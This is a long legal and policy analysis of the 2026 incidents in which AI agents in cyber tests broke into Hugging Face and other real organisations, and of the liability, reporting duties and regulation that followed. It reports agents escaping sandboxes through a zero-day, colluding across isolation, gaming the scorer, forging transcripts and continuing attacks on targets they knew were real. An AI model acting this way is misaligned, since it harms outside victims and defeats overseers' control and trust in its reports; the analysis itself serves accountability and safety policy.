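The threat of export controls may be enough to influence labs without another letter. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites labs to show the government their strongest models before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. When Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Someone familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI went along with the process for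 the limited release of GPT-5.6, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it wasn't quite optimal.

Relations between Anthropic and the Commerce Department have improved a good deal. On 2 September, Lutnick told an interviewer that he trusted the company because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon continues. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in August (Fortune, 2026), but a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain under a different rule. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

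## Who answers for a break-in that AI agents carried out on their own?

On the facts known so far, probably nobody is criminally liable. The main American and British hacking offences require a person who meant to get into a computer without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and nobody at either company seems to have intended it. The companies are easier to hold liable under civil law, because a court can consider whether they were careless or misled the public. California accused OpenAI of both when it sued the company that November.

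### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its production infrastructure, the computers behind its live service (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it while taking a test.

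The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI ran it with the usual filters off, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents could reach one internal server, which supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found a zero-day in that server and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, then found login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

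Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

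OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had discovered one another through the package server. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

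Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the test mistakenly included flaws that nobody could exploit. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead. OpenAI first said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

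The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. They say they have flagged any removal that mattered. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so most of the evidence about what its staff knew comes from OpenAI. That evidence is fairly damaging:

- By 26 May, agents had got online through the package server, and around then an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access.
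- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. They shut that server down, blocked the routes they knew about and told its maker about the flaw.
- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed. Agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

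OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant. An alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that led to Hugging Face a day later. By then, the break-in had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

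### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The security firm Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

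In four of the runs, the fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

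Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, and contrasts them with OpenAI's. The contrast is fair to the models, since none of Anthropic's broke out of anything, but it makes the company look less careful. OpenAI's agents needed an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had left a way out open for months without noticing. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

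The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

### The CFAA, element by element

According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has yet ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) measures intent when an AI system makes the intrusion. The Hugging Face break-in meets most of the act's other requirements.

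**Access.** The agents entered internet-connected computers and copied private files, which is enough for the offence of obtaining information.

Anyone can read Hugging Face's public pages without authorisation, but the agents used other people's credentials and got round security measures. Posting a password online, even carelessly, does not authorise others to use it.

**Damage.** Some of the offences require damage, which the act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Courts have disagreed about whether copying alone qualifies. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software, but the agents altered a private code repository and started their own programs on its clusters, and the company had to rebuild machines. This probably counts as damage under the act.

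A prosecution would most likely fail on intent. Cohen and colleagues point to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which punishes someone who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a strong hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. That may be true, but the recklessness in that section concerns the damage. The section also requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", as does the lesser offence of causing damage without recklessness. A company whose carelessness allowed its agents to break in has not obviously met that requirement.

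Prosecutors could try to prove wilful blindness. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The worst fact for OpenAI is the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But on 5 July its responders investigated and closed the holes they found, which is hard to describe as deliberately avoiding the facts.

**Attribution to the company.** A company is a "person" under the CFAA, and under federal law it commits a crime when an employee commits one on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so prosecutors cannot simply attribute an agent's recorded thought that Hugging Face was off limits to OpenAI as guilty knowledge. In a few cases, courts have treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's own, but they have been much less willing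 to combine employees' states of mind to establish intent.

Even if courts treated agents like employees, OpenAI could argue that these agents were cheating it rather than serving it, because faked test results are useless to the company running the test.

Anthropic's staff told Claude to break into systems, but they believed every target was fake. If someone had watched Opus 4.7 recognise that a target was a real company and let it continue, the access from then on would arguably have been intentional. Closer monitoring can therefore increase a company's criminal risk if nobody acts on what it reveals, but failing to monitor strengthens a negligence claim against the company.

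### The Morris worm

The best-known American precedent for a computer experiment that got out of control is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how weak security was, and he designed the program to go unnoticed. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he had the program copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got one.

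That was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was too clogged for the instructions to help. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the word "intentionally" in the act applied only to the access.

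Cohen and colleagues think the Morris case supports liability whether one blames the AI or the people who switched off its safeguards. The two experiments are alike in that both went further than planned, and nobody was controlling them once they did. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers on which he had no account, and only the amount of copying was an accident. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack targets inside the test. The court could disregard Morris's lack of intent to cause harm because nobody doubted that he intended to get in, and that intent is missing here. A closer parallel would be a student whose worm escaped from a sealed laboratory network, which the Second Circuit did not have to consider.

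They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim go ahead over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Porsche had chosen to send the update to that car, so the comparison has the same weakness.

The comparison with Morris would be stronger if evidence showed that staff restarted the tests on 7 July knowing that agents would get out again. The law often treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain. California calls the attack "foreseeable", which is a much lower standard.

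### Prosecutors and the victim

Executive Order 14409, signed in June, directs the attorney general to give priority to CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. The order affects how actively prosecutors pursue these cases, but they must still prove the same elements of the offence, which a president cannot change. As of early December 2026, no federal charges against OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents appear to be public.

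Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. It reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw that complaint, and quoted its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Prosecutors can go ahead without a victim's support, but Delangue's statement would help the defence. Hugging Face also has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has given it trusted access to OpenAI's models for security work.

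### What a victim could claim

To sue under the CFAA, a victim usually needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts, so Hugging Face would probably pass that threshold easily. It has two years to sue, until about July 2028. But it would have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. The act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI would certainly argue that this exclusion covers its agents.

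To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused harm the law compensates. It would not have to show intent. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, because a California statute in force since January 2026 bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The statute leaves other arguments open, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else contributed to it. OpenAI could point to the exposed credentials and to the flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

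The record of May, June and early July is good evidence of carelessness, but California courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could present its altered and rebuilt machines as damaged property.

British law would lead to similar results. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act applies only to a person who intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer's operation, but they too must know that their actions are unauthorised. The act gives victims no right to sue, so they would also have to rely mainly on negligence.

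*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a close English precedent. Seven boys from a youth detention centre slipped away at night from a working trip to an island in Poole Harbour while their supervisors slept. They took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, because its officers had control of the boys and could foresee that they might take a boat to escape.

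A lab that controls agents with a record of escaping is in much the same position. But the yachts were moored close to the island, while escaped agents can reach computers anywhere on the internet, and a court would hesitate to make a lab answerable to all their owners. Hugging Face could reply that it was not a random victim, because OpenAI's agents had already used its customers' exposed credentials twice in May. It would still face the English limits on claims for financial loss.

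### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite the CFAA or California's hacking statute.

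The choice avoids most of the difficulty of proving intent, because under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, even if nobody meant to deceive. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, in which the company's own alert came first and its staff then contacted Hugging Face.

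The most striking allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such cases. The complaint does not suggest that each was a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and much depends on what counts as losing control. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

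A nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company's servers does not interfere with such a right. California answers that the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet, and that they should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta will therefore want to prove what OpenAI knew before July.

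The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as the violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could lead to far larger penalties. In 2022 a California court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, under the same law and a related one. Orders about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a penalty of either size.

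OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents partly support this, but they are no defence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a longer statement in which OpenAI listed its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

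A group of attorneys general from other states wants to know how the breach happened, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### Did anybody have to report it?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside all three laws.

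Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

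Arnold and Llerena thought that ExploitGym was probably not designed to bring out this behaviour. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that the agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained small forgeries that made one command look like another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and a lawyer for OpenAI could say that a scorer is not a safety control, though developers also read these transcripts to find out what their agents did.

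Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the harm to Hugging Face was so far from mass casualties. That objection also seems weaker now. SB 53's definition of the risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, though the possible harm must still be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The agents went from one foothold to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours, which is at least some evidence of such a risk. A report was arguably due by August, but the law's wording is unclear enough that a company could decide otherwise in good faith.

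Other reporting duties fit even less well. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify, which would be Hugging Face. The EU's duty to report exploited flaws falls on the product's maker and began only after the break-in. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but it also defines these mostly by grave harm to people, property or infrastructure.

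Arnold and Llerena propose that labs report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, including those involving models the public never sees. They would let companies aggregate or anonymise some reports, because a firm that volunteers information currently draws more scrutiny than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it checked its transcripts, and a lab that never checked would have had nothing to disclose.

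## What rules have governments made for frontier labs with such models?

The United States has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. Between June and October 2026, the federal government set up a review of new models before release, signed an accord with six companies and published guidance on running dangerous tests. A lab can ignore all three without breaking a law. State laws such as California's SB 53 are binding but mainly require safety plans and incident reports. The June export order against Anthropic was also binding, but it rested on general export law. Congress is considering rules written for AI, and the European Union already has some.

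### The 30-day review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the export order. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review has four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
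2. A lab may ask the government whether a model it is developing counts.
3. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government choose together which partners get early access.

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order asked for 90 days instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

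The order disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence for AI models, but the disclaimer governs only how to read the section on model releases. Another section leaves every agency's existing powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could use export law against Anthropic without contradicting the order's text.

Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asks Trump to release it. Publishing the threshold would tell other countries what the NSA considers dangerous and could let a lab train a model to score just below it. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret.

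The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because labs have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank firmly opposes Trump but concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Anthropic's models. It seems mostly right about the pressure. A lab that gives in also has less protection than an applicant for a real licence, who would get a written decision and some way to appeal. If the lab has agreed to wait, there is no order for a judge to review.

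The review does not seem to have slowed releases much, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after officials reportedly finished the framework.

### Federal testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and Just Security reports that three more companies agreed in the spring of 2026 to testing before release. CAISI can tell a lab what it found but cannot block a model. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

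Under the June order, the Commerce Department is consulted on the framework, but the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The NSA knows more about state-grade hacking than any other agency. It also breaks into foreign networks, and a month of access to an unreleased model would help it do that. The order subjects government access to limits on use and disclosure, but the public cannot check those limits while the framework is secret.

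### The September accord and the October guidance

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
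- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no regulatory duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies accepted that the measures might eventually become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

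The accord could still have legal effects through consumer-protection law. California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on showing that the company misdescribed its precautions. A signatory that falsely claimed to have all four layers could face the same charge.

The October guidance is much more specific. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test capable agents. NIST is the Commerce Department's standards institute, of which CAISSI is part. The agencies advise labs to give agents access only to what a task requires, to restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and to stop agents from communicating outside intended channels. They also advise labs to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment.

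This advice closely fits the failure at OpenAI, where supposedly isolated agents worked together through a shared server. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI resumed its tests in July after closing only the escape routes it knew about.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that bypass the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company, whereas most of SB 53's reporting categories do. The break-in at Hugging Face and the earlier escapes in May clearly fit. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because its staff had told Claude to attack targets, though only fictional ones.

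The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. All of this is optional. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing such tests. The guidance also encourages labs to use independent auditors. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few small research groups such as METR when they could hire established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that labs now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

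### Trusted access as private licensing

Labs also decide who may use their models' strongest hacking abilities and on what conditions, and they can withdraw permission, much as a licensing office does.

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. Just Security counts 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and 40 additional organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to more people because individual security professionals can apply by verifying their identity.

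These programmes give defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar models. They also let a company make a decision with public consequences without publishing its criteria or hearing appeals. An exporter who is refused a licence can at least appeal within the Commerce Department. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. RUSI does not object to tiers in themselves, but it wants shared standards for who sets them and what recourse an excluded organisation has. Some admitted researchers are also unsure what kind of access they have.

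A private licence controls who can use a model only if the security behind it works. At least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

The White House has influenced which organisations get access to these models. In the spring it reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing. The June order invited labs to choose trusted partners jointly with the government. On 26 June, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 while the export order was in force.

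OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day. It had planned an open release, but at the government's request it first gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such influence to favour friends, for example by letting one party's committee have a powerful model before an election but not the other's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

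Small organisations have been the hardest to reach. Soon after Glasswing began, *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) noted that no government programme would let a town's water authority or a regional hospital use such a model to scan its systems. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, which could spare software maintainers some duplicate reports. But Krishnan points out that a hospital without a security team may not be able to act on what a model finds.

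### The Pentagon as a customer

A government can also pressure a lab by threatening to stop buying from it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

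After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March 2026, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim. She found that the designation under the first statute was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products.

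The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two judges in the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remains in effect but does not lift the designation under the 2018 act.

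The judges in Washington disagreed about the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this covers only hostile actors. The majority held that to manipulate something is to control it skilfully, so the supplier's motive does not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group for technology companies, objects that the ruling treats open contract terms like sabotage.

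The wording gives the majority some support, since "maliciously" modifies only one item in the list. Henderson's reading still seems to fit a law about secret tampering better, because the Pentagon knew exactly what Anthropic's restrictions were. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

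If the decision stands, the government could presumably use the same reasoning to exclude a lab that refused to let the military use its model for certain hacking operations. Executive Order 14093, the 2023 order on spyware, takes nearly the opposite approach and counts it in a vendor's favour if the vendor cuts off customers who abuse its product.

### May the government stop a release?

Export law currently lets the government impede a release by sending a letter, without a hearing. The bills before Congress would replace this improvised power with other powers, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

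Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. CISA would write the rules on which models and incidents the bill covers.

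Three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government act before a model is released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

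The two approaches would address different problems. A power to block releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A shutdown order could have stopped it only if officials had known about it, and OpenAI itself did not understand what was happening until the attack was over. The Senate draft would suit a case like Fable 5 better, since the company could present its evidence to a judge.

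A House draft from June appears to rely on disclosure instead. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, is a broader framework for overseeing frontier labs. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to it, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

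The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under those rules, the government could still have acted within hours in the June episode, but it would have had to publish its reasons and defend them.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, meaning the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier. The act's duties apply whether or not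 a company signs the code.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold. It also points out that the code asks labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that labs are reluctant to open their models to an office that can punish them. The act may not cover a model that a lab shares only with American partners, since the lab might not have put it on the EU market.

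Britain has no equivalent law. AISI tests models with the labs' consent and cannot stop a release. Its dependence on the labs, and on Washington, became clear in June when the export order cut off its access to Anthropic's models. RUSI reports that a group of companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, has since announced plans for a British "sovereign" frontier model.

### Nuclear materials, weapons contractors and critical infrastructure

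Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, compares Mythos Preview to the atomic bomb. He argues that nuclear weapons changed which states could coerce others, and that a model like this could give almost anyone a power that only strong governments used to have, though he does not claim that the two are equally destructive. He also cites the hacking tools that leaked from the NSA in 2017 and were used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which he says caused $10 billion in damage.

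The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to regulation, though it is useful for thinking about theft. Controls on nuclear material work largely because enriched uranium is scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly, and anyone can already download GLM-5.3. The same model also repairs software, as Krishnan acknowledges, so locking it away deprives defenders of a useful tool, while locking up a warhead does not. Some security experts reject the catastrophic framing, arguing in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that established security measures can largely control the danger.

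The Pentagon's position on Claude amounts to treating a lab as a weapons contractor, whose customer decides how to use the product within the law. The government would then regulate labs mainly through clearances and contract terms, as it does exploit suppliers such as Trenchant. But those suppliers depend on a few government customers and build tools to order, while a frontier lab has mostly private customers and keeps changing the model after selling access. Anthropic kept its conditions on use even after losing a $200 million contract.

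Krishnan's practical proposals draw on the regulation of aviation and nuclear power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground every aircraft of one type when it finds an unsafe condition, without the usual public consultation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to keep cyber protection plans and monitor them continuously. Krishnan proposes similar rules for the utilities and hospitals that attackers would target, though a regulator could be given similar powers over labs.

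Congress would have to grant those powers first, and Krishnan notes that it has failed for two decades to make infrastructure companies share information about threats. Aviation regulators also have agreed standards for what makes an aircraft unsafe, whereas in June the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether a jailbreak that worked on several older models was a defect. A regulator can be fairly sure that a grounded aircraft will stay on the ground, but not that a withdrawn model will stay out of use if its weights are already on thousands of computers.
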